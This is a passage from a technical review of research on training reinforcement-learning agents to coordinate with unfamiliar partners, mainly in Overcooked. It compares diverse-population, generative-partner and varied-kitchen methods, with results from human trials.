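PopGen also had the highest average score in every game, including 121 in Overcooked, compared with 86 for CoMeDi. But the Overcooked average depends heavily on one test partner.

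| Test partner in Overcooked | PopGen | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 |
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 |
| Fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 |

The main agent did adapt to its partner. It loaded about five onions per game when its partner only served, and almost none when its partner loaded them. But the first two partners in the table differ only in whether they start the pot, and the main agent delivered 8.1 soups per game with the one that does and 0.7 with the one that doesn't. With the second, it started the pot less than once per game on average. The partners' descriptions may have covered the main jobs in the kitchen but not every way of dividing them.

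CoMeDi's main agent learned partly by imitation, while the others learned by playing with their partners, so the comparison with CoMeDi tests the training method as well as the partners. A fairer test would be to train the main agent the same way with each set of partners.

Fictitious co-play, which uses partners from separate runs at different levels of skill, may also have been at a disadvantage, because it had four training runs here, compared with 32 in Strouse and colleagues' original experiment. In Overcooked, the self-play partners mostly carried onions and delivered almost no soup, even when paired with copies of themselves, so a main agent had little chance to learn the whole job from them. In Rendezvous, four self-play partners covered an average of 2.8 of the four landmarks. That is almost exactly what chance would produce, since four independent choices among four equally likely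 landmarks cover an average of 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 2.7, though Teiletche and colleagues call it a collapse in variety. More runs would probably have covered the remaining landmarks.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of different PopGen partners in Overcooked from one to eight, filling any remaining places with copies to keep the total at eight. With one or two different partners, every main agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. The average score rose by 34% with the fourth partner and then levelled off, as did the diversity of the descriptions. One would expect this if a few partners are enough to require most of the important best responses in a kitchen with only a few jobs.

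All the test partners followed fixed scripts, which probably favoured PopGen. Its training partners are also short programs that follow a recognisable plan, and one that specialises in carrying onions to the pot is very close to the test partner that only loads onions. The researchers did not show the language model the test scripts, but a person and a language model are likely to come up with some of the same ways to play Overcooked. A trained network can have habits that nobody would think to describe, and people change their plans during a game. No published test has yet paired PopGen's main agents with trained networks or people.

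## Why more variety can fail to help

The main agent can learn several ways of playing from a varied set of partners, but this helps only if it can work out which kind of partner it has and adjust in time. If it can't, more variety makes it harder to find one fixed way of playing that suits them all.

### What an agent gains by remembering

In the corridor with ten passes, where half the partners always go left and half always go right, an agent that copies its partner's first move averages 9.5 points. An agent without memory averages only 5, even if it trained with the same partners.

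The gain from remembering depends on the mix of partners. If 90% of partners go left, an agent without memory averages 9 points by always going left, and remembering raises this only to 9.9. With an even mix, remembering adds 4.5 points instead of 0.9. Greater variety therefore gives the agent a stronger reason to adapt, but an agent that never learns to adapt also loses more points.

A training population can be lopsided even if it contains every convention, because some conventions are easier to discover than others. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, correct this by sorting the partners into groups that play well together. For each episode, the program picks a group, with every group equally likely, and then a partner from that group. This assumes that strangers are equally likely to follow any convention. If 90% of strangers go left, an agent that has learned to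 guess evenly on the first pass and then copy its partner still scores 9.5, only 0.4 points less than it would have scored with the right assumption.

Real partners are less consistent. Suppose each partner goes to its usual side only 80% of the time, and the agent goes to whichever side it has seen more often.

| What the agent uses | Expected score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No memory | 5.0 |
| The first pass only | 6.6 |
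| All earlier passes | 7.2 |
| The partner's usual side, known in advance | 8.0 |

A longer memory helps here because a single observation can mislead, but the agent still can't match one that knew its partner from the start.

### Settling for one safe answer

Memory makes it possible for an agent to adapt to its partner, but the agent may not learn to do so in training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, the sender sees a random number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. The guesser sees the letter and scores 1 for naming the right number, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to guess. The guesser then sees the number. Each sender has its own code, such as A for 1 and C for 2.

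If all 24 possible codes are equally common, a guesser that ignores earlier rounds is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per guess on average. Its best choice is never to guess, which scores 0. A guesser that remembers the code can answer whenever it has seen the letter before, and can work out the fourth letter from the other three, so it has to decline only about three times per game and scores about 13.

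A guesser that has only begun to use its memory still makes many wrong guesses, so training may teach it to stop guessing before its memory becomes useful. Once it has stopped, remembering the code does not increase its reward. Ni and colleagues call such a policy a static generalist. In their experiment, a single guesser trained with every sender did about as well as their more specialised method when there were few senders, but fell behind as the number grew.

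### Five training populations compared

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, tested whether a more varied population leads to a better main agent. They first used quality-diversity search to produce an unusually varied population for Overcooked. The search sorted teams into 1,000 cells by how often they took an onion, took a dish and put an ingredient in a pot. It tried 25,000 teams, creating new ones by altering the networks' weights or exchanging partners between existing teams, and kept the best team it found for each cell. A team that hardly ever took a dish could therefore be kept, as long as no better team fell in the same cell.

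Hedayatian and colleagues compared this population with four others, each of 36 agents, made by fictitious co-play, maximum entropy training, trajectory diversity and hidden-utility self-play. They trained main agents with each population in six kitchens, using PPO, a network with memory and three random seeds. They then tested the main agents with unseen partners from a public benchmark.

They also tried to measure how much each main agent relied on what it had learned about its partner. The main agent played half an episode with one training partner and the other half with a second. The measure is

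Δ = (score with the first partner throughout) − (score with the swap).

If the main agent has formed expectations about its first partner, those expectations will be wrong for the second, and the agent's score should fall. Hedayatian and colleagues therefore treat a large Δ as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others intend. The table gives averages over the six kitchens.

| Training population | Spread in skill | Spread of behaviour | Drop after a swap (Δ) | Score with unseen partners |
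|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility self-play | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Maximum entropy | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Trajectory diversity | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious co-play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality-diversity search | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The spread in skill is the variance of the teams' average scores. The spread in behaviour measures how much the teams differ in how often they do each sub-task. The behaviour measure is on a logarithmic scale, so the gap between 10.34 and 8.61 is larger than it looks.

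The population with the widest spread of behaviour produced the worst main agent. Hedayatian and colleagues calculated rank correlations with the final score, which are 1 if a measure puts the populations in the same order as the score and −1 if it puts them in the opposite order. The correlation was −0.4 for the spread of behaviour, 0.3 for the spread in skill and 0.7 for the drop after a swap. They conclude that a population should make it easy for the main agent to learn to model its partners, and that variety alone is a poor guide.

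### How far to trust the comparison

With only five populations, these correlations could easily be due to chance. If the order were random, a correlation of 0.7 or more would occur about 12% of the time, and one of −0.4 or less about 26% of the time. The negative correlation depends entirely on the quality-diversity population. Among the other four, the correlation with the final score is 0.2 for the spread of behaviour and 0.4 for the drop after a swap.

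To make the search manageable, Hedayatian and colleagues built the quality-diversity population from a single trained network, changing only its last layer. All the partners therefore process the game the same way up to that layer, and may share many habits that the counts of onions and dishes don't capture. They also differ little in skill. Strouse and colleagues found that removing less skilled partners from fictitious co-play cut its score with human proxies by more than half, so the lack of weak partners may explain part of the poor result.

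The choice of test partners probably favoured hidden-utility self-play. The benchmark's designers trained those partners with random rewards for events in the kitchen and kept the ones that differed most, which is nearly how hidden-utility self-play produces its training partners. Its main agent, which came first, had therefore practised with partners much like the ones in the test.

The swap test has its own problem. If a partner with the opposite habit takes over halfway through the ten passes in the corridor, an agent that adapts quickly recovers and shows only a small drop.

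| Main agent | Same partner throughout | Partner swapped | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Copies the partner's first move for the rest of the game | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Copies the partner's most recent move | 9.5 | 8.5 | 1 |

The last agent is clearly the best at responding to partners, but its drop is much smaller than that of the agent that never reconsiders. The test can separate agents that ignore their partners from agents that respond to them, but a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a better agent. An agent that ignored its partner would show an average drop of about zero. The figure of −8.55 is a negative drop, which means that swaps raised the score, perhaps because a new partner sometimes freed two cooks that were stuck.

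The experiment is therefore good evidence that a wide range of sub-task counts isn't enough, but weak evidence that variety does harm. Partners can differ in their counts without requiring different responses from the main agent, which might treat a partner that fetches four onions exactly like one that fetches eight. Two partners with equal counts might also require different responses, for example if they walk round the kitchen in opposite directions.

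Adding more partners made by the same method has given more encouraging results. With PopGen, Teiletche and colleagues found that average scores rose with the number of different partners, up to about four. In Counter Circuit, Ni and colleagues found that even a single main agent trained with all the partners improved as their number grew from 5 to 75. A designer can therefore reasonably expect more partners of a useful kind to help, but can't pick the best method for making them by measuring which one produces the most varied behaviour.

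### Games in which co-player variety made no difference

The value of variety also depends on the game. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained populations of different sizes in four games. The agents in a population learned together, with players drawn at random for each episode, so a population of one is ordinary self-play.

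McKee and colleagues devised a measure called expected action variation to compare variety across such different games. They put each agent in the same situation many times, recorded how often it chose each action, and compared the results for every pair of agents over many situations. The measure is 0 if all the agents always choose the same action and 1 if they always choose different ones. At 0.5, two randomly chosen agents are as likely to differ as to agree.

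Larger populations were more varied in all four games, although the training did not reward variety. But they produced better agents in only two of the games.

| Game | Players | What they do | Effect of a larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 2 | Cook and deliver soup for a shared reward | Better scores |
| Capture the Flag | 4 | Two teams try to take each other's flag | Better results |
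| HarvestPatch | 6 | Collect apples, which regrow only if others remain nearby | None found |
| Traffic Navigation | 8 | Reach changing destinations without colliding | None found |

In Capture the Flag, the Elo rating rose from 751 with one agent (self-play) to 936 with two, 1,042 with four, 1,123 with eight and 1,145 with sixteen. By Elo's formula, a team from a population of two should score about 74% against a self-play team, but a team from a population of sixteen should score only about 53% against one from a population of eight. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first few co-players. Overcooked showed the same pattern.

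In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, agents trained through self-play earned about as much as agents trained in populations of eight. The differences between population sizes were no larger than expected from chance, although McKee and colleagues ran only five populations of each size in these games and could have missed a small effect.

Some possible reasons lie in the games. In Traffic Navigation, an agent can often avoid a collision by watching where the others are, without knowing their habits. Eight copies of the same agent heading for different destinations also create plenty of varied situations. In HarvestPatch, taking an apple gives an immediate reward whoever else is playing, so meeting different co-players may not change what an agent should do. McKee and colleagues didn't test these explanations, but the explanations fit the idea of a coverage set, in which new partners matter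 only if they require new responses.

The measure has a weakness similar to that of sub-task counts. Two agents that take different steps towards the same place count as different, and random choices also affect the result. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can lead to identical outcomes.

They also used the measure to check whether rewards made agents more varied. In HarvestPatch, they gave agents an extra reward for reaching a particular division of the apples between themselves and others. Populations of four became significantly more varied when each agent had a different target, but not when they all had the same one. This supports giving policy explorers different rewards, at least as a way to produce variety.

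### Unfamiliar situations instead of unfamiliar conventions

Variety can also help for a reason that has little to do with recognising partners. Gessler and colleagues found that agents often fail with strangers because they end up in unfamiliar positions. Their clearest example of this benefit is a small guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The other player sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The guesser can always tell which animal it is from whether the number is odd or even, whichever button the first player pressed.

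A guesser that understands odd and even numbers can play with anyone, so the players don't need a convention. But in self-play, each pair settles on a few buttons, and the guesser never learns what the other bulbs mean. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs this way, and the guessers failed with other pairs' button-pressers. They trained another guesser with a partner that pressed buttons at random. This partner had no strategy for the guesser to learn, but it lit every bulb, and the guesser then scored perfectly with all the pairs' button-pressers.

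Their Overcooked experiment applied the same idea by starting self-play from positions saved from games between agents from separate runs. The agents trained for no more steps than ordinary self-play agents. In Counter Circuit, their average score with agents from other runs rose from 59 to 140, and none of the pairings failed completely any more. Their scores with copies of themselves also rose, from 163 to 184 in Counter Circuit and from 214 to 269 in Coordination Ring, so the new starting positions improved their play in general as well as their play with unfamiliar partners.

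In two other kitchens, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents already scored as well with partners from other training runs as with copies of themselves, to within two points. This leaves no gap for a varied population to close, so we can learn little from these kitchens about how it helps with unfamiliar conventions.

### Where practice in new positions isn't enough

Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which coverage alone shouldn't solve the problem. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, and only one can see the recipe for the next dish. In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, that cook can give up some reward to press a button that shows the other the recipe. In the Test-Time Protocol kitchens, they have no such button but learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. In the Demo Cook kitchens, they have neither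 the button nor this feedback, and one has to infer the recipe from what the other puts in the pot.

Self-play agents scored roughly 145 to 195 with copies of themselves in these kitchens. The table shows the average scores with partners from other runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play from saved positions | Other-Play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
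| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Saved positions helped in most of the kitchens, but in the first four the average score stayed below zero. Self-play agents often put an ingredient on a particular counter as a private signal. An agent doesn't learn what an unfamiliar partner means by the ingredient just from seeing that counter in more positions.

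Fictitious co-play had the highest score in each of those four kitchens, which suggests that varied partners can help in ways that varied positions don't. But an agent that delivered nothing and pressed no buttons would score 0, so an average of 6 shows little successful cooperation. Fictitious co-play also did worst in both Demo Cook kitchens. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and think a larger one might have done better.

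The two explanations therefore apply to different games. In the usual Overcooked kitchens, much of the benefit of varied partners may come from the new positions they create, while in games with hidden information, the agent also has to learn how its partner communicates. To test this, researchers could train one main agent with varied partners and another with copies of itself, starting the second agent's games from positions those partners had reached. If both agents did equally well with unfamiliar partners, exposure to the varied partners' conventions would have added nothing.

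### Predicting what the partner will do

The researchers behind these experiments have mostly changed what the main agent meets, while others have changed how it learns to respond. One simple addition is to make the main agent predict the next state of the game, as in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Its network compresses the history of the episode into a list of numbers, z, and uses z both to choose actions and to make the prediction. Training maximises

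expected return − λ × average of −log p(next state | z, own action),

where λ sets the importance of the prediction. The next state depends on the partner's move as well as the agent's own, so the network can't predict it well without some idea of what the partner will do.

The researchers combined varied partners with varied kitchens. Others had tried this combination with a standard network and got poor results, which suggests that the main agent couldn't make use of so much variety. With the prediction task, the agent predicted its partners' movements much better than chance. Removing the task clearly lowered its scores with agents from other training runs.

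### Choosing a specialist for each kind of partner

Ni and colleagues avoid asking one policy to suit everybody. Their method trains several specialists and switches between them during the game. It works as follows:

1. Train a varied set of partners, in this case with random rewards.
2. Measure the similarity of partners from runs A and B by dividing their cross-play scores by their self-play scores, [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]. In the corridor, this is 1 for two runs with the same convention and 0 for two with opposite conventions.
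3. Group similar partners together and train a specialist to play with each group.
4. For each group, train a network to predict what a partner will do next, such as taking an onion from the pile or delivering a soup. Train one more network on all the groups.
5. During a game, compare each group's predictions with those of the general network, add up the differences so far, and use the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

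Since the method has nothing to go on at the start of a game, it begins with a random specialist.

Ni and colleagues tested the method in seven Overcooked kitchens with ten training partners and ten unseen ones. It did at least as well as a single main agent in six kitchens when the cooks had a full view, and in all seven when their view was limited. Removing either the grouping or the selection lowered the average score. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the method's advantage over the single agent grew with the number of training partners, so using variety better increased the benefit of adding partners.

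The test was fairly mild, because the unseen partners came from the same procedure as the training partners and kept the same policy throughout an episode. The method did better with a longer history of observations, as in the corridor with inconsistent partners. But old observations can mislead when a partner changes its plan, and a method that uses only recent steps might then do better. The specialists also need separate training, so the whole method takes more computing than training a single main agent if each policy trains for equally long.

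### Leading a partner that can adapt

An agent that recognises and follows its partner's convention can still do badly, because the partner may be able to play in a better way. Sriraman and colleagues attribute this to the usual training partners, which stick to one convention. A main agent that never meets a flexible partner has no reason to try to change what its partner does.

Suppose that in the corridor, passing on the right scores 1 and passing on the left scores 0.5. Every partner starts on the left. Some always stay there, while others copy whatever the main agent did on the previous pass. Over ten passes, a main agent that always goes left scores 5 with both kinds. If it instead goes right on the first two passes to see whether the partner follows, it collides once with a flexible partner and then passes on the right nine times, scoring 9. With a fixed partner, it collides twice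 and goes back to the left, scoring 4. This test raises the main agent's average score if more than a fifth of partners are flexible.

ConventionPlay creates both kinds of partner. It first trains partners with fixed conventions and sorts them into groups. It then trains flexible partners, each with only some of the groups, so that each can follow some conventions but not others. The main agent trains against this mixture and has to find out what its partner can do. It isn't rewarded for influencing its partner, so steering the partner helps only if it raises the game score. Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay did better than earlier methods with partners that could follow several conventions.

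Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, do reward influence. They suspected that in longer tasks, where several agents have to act in sequence before anyone scores, varied partners might never discover good teamwork in the first place. Their method, influence-based team steering, begins by training a set of teams with a bonus for variety and a bonus for actions that lead a teammate to follow up. For agent i and teammate j, the second bonus is

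max( q(j follows up | situation, i's action) − ω(j follows up | situation), 0 ),

averaged over all teammates. Here q and ω are learned estimates of the probability that j will take a particularly useful action within the next few steps, with and without knowledge of what i did. If putting an onion on the counter raises this probability from 0.3 to 0.7, the bonus is 0.4. Sheng and Paleja also tried simply rewarding agents for handing things to each other, but this could lead to pointless exchanges that earned the bonus without producing soup.

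Next, they train a network to recognise which of the teams a game most resembles. If p(m) is the estimated probability of team m and S(m) is that team's normalised score, the quality of the current teamwork is

Q = Σ p(m) S(m).

The main agent then earns a bonus whenever Q rises over a short period. Suppose one team has a score of 1 and another has 0.4. If the probability that the game resembles the better team rises from 20% to 70%, Q rises from 0.52 to 0.82, and the bonus is 0.3 times a constant. A fall in Q carries no penalty, so an agent could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by alternating between good and bad teamwork. Only the ordinary reward discourages this. The football system avoids the problem by making the penalty for losing the ball equal to the reward for winning it.

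### What steering achieved

Sheng and Paleja tested the method in three kitchens, with teams of two and three. It helped most in Pipeline, where the agents have to pass onions along a chain before they can start cooking. With simulated partners, it scored 232 with two agents and 148 with three, against 199 and 127 for maximum entropy training. In the two-agent version of Asymmetric Advantages, where an onion supply is close to the pot, ordinary self-play scored slightly higher, 801 to 776.

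GPT-5-mini, a language model, then played partners with agreeable, extraverted or neurotic personalities. Influence-based steering averaged 187 across all kitchens and team sizes. The best alternative was GAMMA, which creates partners with a generative model and averaged 159, followed by maximum entropy training at 134 and fictitious co-play at 111. Influence-based steering did better than fictitious co-play in all 18 combinations of kitchen, team size and personality, and better than maximum entropy training in 13.

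In a study with 30 people, ten played alone with an agent and twenty played in pairs with one. The new method did significantly better than both maximum entropy training and GAMMA in two of the six settings, the two-player Pipeline and the three-player Forced Coordination. In Pipeline, it scored 251, compared with 217 and 174. The differences in the other four settings weren't significant, but with ten people or ten pairs per setting, the study could detect only fairly large differences. The game advanced only after everyone had chosen an action, so the agents didn't have to keep up with people acting in real time.

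These comparisons change the training partners and the main agent's reward together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from each. Steering also can't lead a team to a way of cooperating that none of the training teams discovered. In the three-agent Pipeline kitchen, all the trained agents still scored below a simple strategy written by hand.

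## What happens with human partners

Trials with people are expensive, so there are only a few, mostly in the game Overcooked. They show fairly clearly that an agent needs more than self-play in a single kitchen layout to work well with people, but less clearly that it needs to train with varied partners.

### Doing without recordings of people

Before fictitious co-play, the best way to prepare an Overcooked agent for people was to train it with a model that imitated recorded human games. Strouse and colleagues wanted to know whether self-play partners could replace that model, since recordings are expensive and can raise privacy concerns. They recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person played 20 one-minute games, with partners and kitchens in random order. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred and how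 strongly.

The fictitious co-play agent had trained with frozen partners from separate runs at three levels of skill. The trial compared it with agents from three other methods, all with the same learning algorithm and type of network:

- self-play
- population play, in which 32 agents learn together in random pairs
- behavioural cloning play, in which the agent trains with a model that imitates people

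Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup on average, and did at least as well as the other teams in every kitchen. Removing the less skilled training partners lowered the score significantly, as it had with human proxies. People also preferred this agent to each of the others. They preferred behavioural cloning play to population play, even though the two led to about the same number of deliveries.

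The agents' movements may explain why fictitious co-play did well. People stood still for much of the game. Skilled self-play partners rarely do, so an agent trained only with them could get stuck behind a person. The fictitious co-play agent moved more than the others in four of the five kitchens. It also used both cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents relied heavily on one.

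The comparison with human data is weaker than it looks because it relies on few recordings. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of this data, about ten minutes of play at the trial's speed, to build the imitation of human players that the agent trained with. The result is good evidence that a designer can manage without recordings, but an agent trained with an imitation built from more of them might have done better.

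### Generating new partners with GAMMA

A set of saved partners may still miss the ways in which people play, however carefully the designer chooses it. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, therefore used saved partners to train a model that can produce new ones. Their method, GAMMA, works as follows:

1. Collect recorded games, either between simulated partners or between people.
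2. Train an encoder, a network that turns a recorded game into 16 numbers, z, describing how one of the players played.
3. At the same time, train a decoder, which predicts that player's next action from z and the game so far.
4. In each of the main agent's training episodes, draw a new z at random and use the decoder as the partner.

The encoder gives a range of likely values for z, written as a probability distribution q(z | game). Training the two networks maximises the average over the recorded games of

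Σ log p(action | z, game so far) − β KL( q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I) ).

The sum covers every step of the game and is higher when the decoder gives a high probability to the action the player took. The KL divergence measures how far q is from N(0, I), a standard normal distribution, and β sets the size of this penalty. Without the penalty, the values of z for different games could end up far apart, and a randomly drawn z might produce a partner whose behavior makes no sense.

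A z between those of two recorded players can produce a partner with some of each player's habits. This isn't always useful. In the corridor, a partner halfway between one that always goes left and one that always goes right might choose a side at random.

Liang and colleagues also use a small number of human games to adjust the model after training it on simulated partners. They average the z values of those games and draw new values around that average, so the main agent spends more of its training with partners that play like people.

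Eighty people recruited through Prolific played with nine agents in random order, in games of 60 seconds. The games took place in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second has a similar layout but also offers tomatoes, and a cook who adds the wrong ingredient can ruin the soup. The table shows the average scores.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
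|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Fictitious co-play, with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| CoMeDi, with GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Maximum entropy, with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Imitation of people | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Human games, with GAMMA | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Maximum entropy and human games, with GAMMA | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Each simulated set of partners appears both with and without GAMMA, so the comparison shows how much the generated partners helped. Results improved in all six cases, although the gain for maximum entropy training in Counter Circuit wasn't significant. The same saved partners can therefore be much more useful if the designer uses them to generate others.

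GAMMA couldn't make up for a strategy that was missing from its training games. CoMeDi's partners never learned to cook with tomatoes, so the model trained on their games didn't produce any partners that did. CoMeDi rewards partners for recovering from positions that others have left, and a soup with the wrong ingredients can't be fixed.

The effect of human data depended on the kitchen. In Multi-strategy Counter, the agent trained with an imitation of people did better than any of the three trained directly with simulated partners, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found in the standard kitchens. In Counter Circuit, it did worse than maximum entropy training. Adding human games to the best simulated partners raised GAMMA's score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter, but the second gain is only slightly larger than its standard error. Liang and colleagues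 put the final agent's lead over the strongest earlier methods at 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in Multi-strategy Counter, but the scores in their table imply 20% and 9%, and the second lead isn't significant.

Adjusting a model with a small amount of human data can also make results worse. In an earlier round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues' agent scored 104 in Multi-strategy Counter when they adjusted only the decoder with the human games, but 34 when they also adjusted the encoder. They think the model fitted the few available games too closely. A stronger penalty on changes to the model largely solved this in simulation.

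People's ratings mostly agreed with the scores. People tended to find the GAMMA agents more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. One person noticed that after they began leaving onions on the counter to save time, the agent did the same.

### One agent in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, dropped the varied partners and varied the kitchen instead. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains a single agent in self-play and gives it a new kitchen for each episode. It maximises

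the average of J(π, π; m) over all kitchens m,

where J(π, π; m) is the self-play score in kitchen m.

Training on varied layouts can help an agent work with strangers, even though it meets only itself in training. Jha and colleagues used a small game to show how. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score while they stand on two different green squares, one above them and one below. If the squares never move, a self-play pair can settle on a fixed rule about who goes up, and an agent from another run may have learned the opposite rule. If the squares and starting positions change every time, a fixed rule stops working, so each agent has a reason to respond to where the other is going. An agent trained this way scored 0.93 with partners from other runs in an arrangement it had never seen, where the best possible score was about 0.96.

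The benefit was smaller when the game allowed more conventions. With a second pair of squares in another colour, the agents could score on either pair. The agent trained in changing surroundings scored only 0.40 with partners from other runs, compared with 0.25 for fictitious co-play and 0.08 for self-play. Varied surroundings seem to prevent some conventions but not others.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places the pots, ingredients, plates and serving areas at random. The program can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. They kept the five standard kitchens out of training and trained every method for 3 billion steps.

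They then recruited 80 people from Prolific, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. Each person played 200-step games with the different agents in random order. They mainly compared the new agent with agents trained by self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions. These other agents had trained in the test kitchen, which put the new agent at a disadvantage.

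The new agent scored significantly higher with people than fictitious co-play did, but lower than E3T. People nevertheless rated it above E3T on average over seven questions, including how well it adapted and how frustrating it was. A version with extra training in the test kitchen also got significantly better ratings than E3T. The new agent had the fewest collisions with people, and Jha and colleagues noticed that it often moved out of the way even when it lost points by doing so. They suggest that an agent that adapts to a person with a poor strategy may score lower than one that just carries on with the task.

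These results are strong evidence that an agent need not train with a varied population to work with people, since neither of the two best methods used one. Part of the reason may be that changing the kitchen puts an agent in many unfamiliar positions, which Gessler and colleagues found useful even without new partners. In Counter Circuit, ordinary self-play agents followed a fixed route, while the agent trained in many kitchens used most of the floor.

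Fictitious co-play was the only population method in the trial, so the trial doesn't show that varied kitchens are better than varied partners in general. In Liang and colleagues' trial, maximum entropy training scored almost three times as much as fictitious co-play in Counter Circuit. E3T's partly random partner is also a simple source of variety, though it comes from a single training run.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

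Jha and colleagues also tried combining the two kinds of variety by adding E3T's partly random partner to training in many kitchens. With partners from other runs, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected the combination needed a larger network and longer training.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, published in 2026, describes a more successful combination. The method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains several agents in separate self-play runs, each in many kitchens. Six of these agents, each saved at an early, middle and late stage, become the partners. The main agent then trains with these frozen partners in many kitchens and learns to predict the next state of the game. Its full objective is to maximise

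average of J(π, σ; m) − λ × average prediction error,

where the first average covers all kitchens m and all partners σ, and λ is the weight of the prediction task. With λ at zero and only one kitchen, this would be the objective of fictitious co-play. With λ at zero and a copy of the main agent as the only partner, it would be the objective of Cross-Environment Cooperation.

The researchers first tested the method in a foraging game. Two agents move on a grid with two goals and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. All the methods did well with familiar partners and familiar goal positions. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When the goal positions and partners were both new, it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

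This is the clearest case where varying the surroundings wasn't enough. Moving the goals prevents agents from always meeting on the same square, but they can still learn a rule that works wherever the goals are, such as going to the one nearer the top. Agents trained in two separate runs could learn different rules, and an agent would need experience with other partners to cope with both rules.

The trial with people again used the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit kitchens. The researchers assigned each of 73 people from Prolific to one kitchen, where they played one game of 200 steps with an agent from each of six methods, in random order. The methods were Cross-Environment Co-Play, fictitious co-play, maximum entropy training, CoMeDi, Cross-Environment Cooperation and PACE, which rewards an agent for working out who its partner is. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher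 than the other five, even though it hadn't trained in the test kitchens and four of them had. People also rated it as the most adaptable agent, and as less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the others.

Some evidence also suggests that the agent recognised how skilled its partner was. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the agent's compressed record of the episode whether an AI partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier became more accurate as the episode went on. When they applied it to games with people, those it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked, on average. In one situation in Coordination Ring, if its AI partner was well trained, the agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot. With a less skilled partner, the agent tended to walk to a pot that needed only one more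 onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

The human trial can't show how much of the improvement came from varied partners. Cross-Environment Cooperation had neither varied partners nor the prediction task, so the lack of either could explain its lower score. The researchers tested the new method without the prediction task, but only with AI partners. The new method also needed much more training, because each partner trained for 3 billion steps before the main agent started training. Jha and colleagues' agent was still improving when they stopped training it at 3 billion steps, so longer training might have reduced the difference in scores.

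The new method did best with people, but its training partners were the least varied by one measure. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much each method's partners disagreed about what to do in the same situations. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, the divergence was 0.30 for the new method, 0.31 for fictitious co-play, 0.34 for maximum entropy training and 0.43 for CoMeDi. The result agrees with Hedayatian and colleagues' finding that a wider spread of behaviour doesn't reliably produce a better main agent.

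### When people dislike a high-scoring partner

In the Overcooked trials, people usually liked the agents that scored well, but the results were different in Hanabi. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without knowing which was which. One agent had learned with Other-Play, the relabelling method. The other, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions.

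The scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Experienced players were especially negative about Other-Play, while beginners rated the two agents about the same. Three people reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had scored 70 points in total over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

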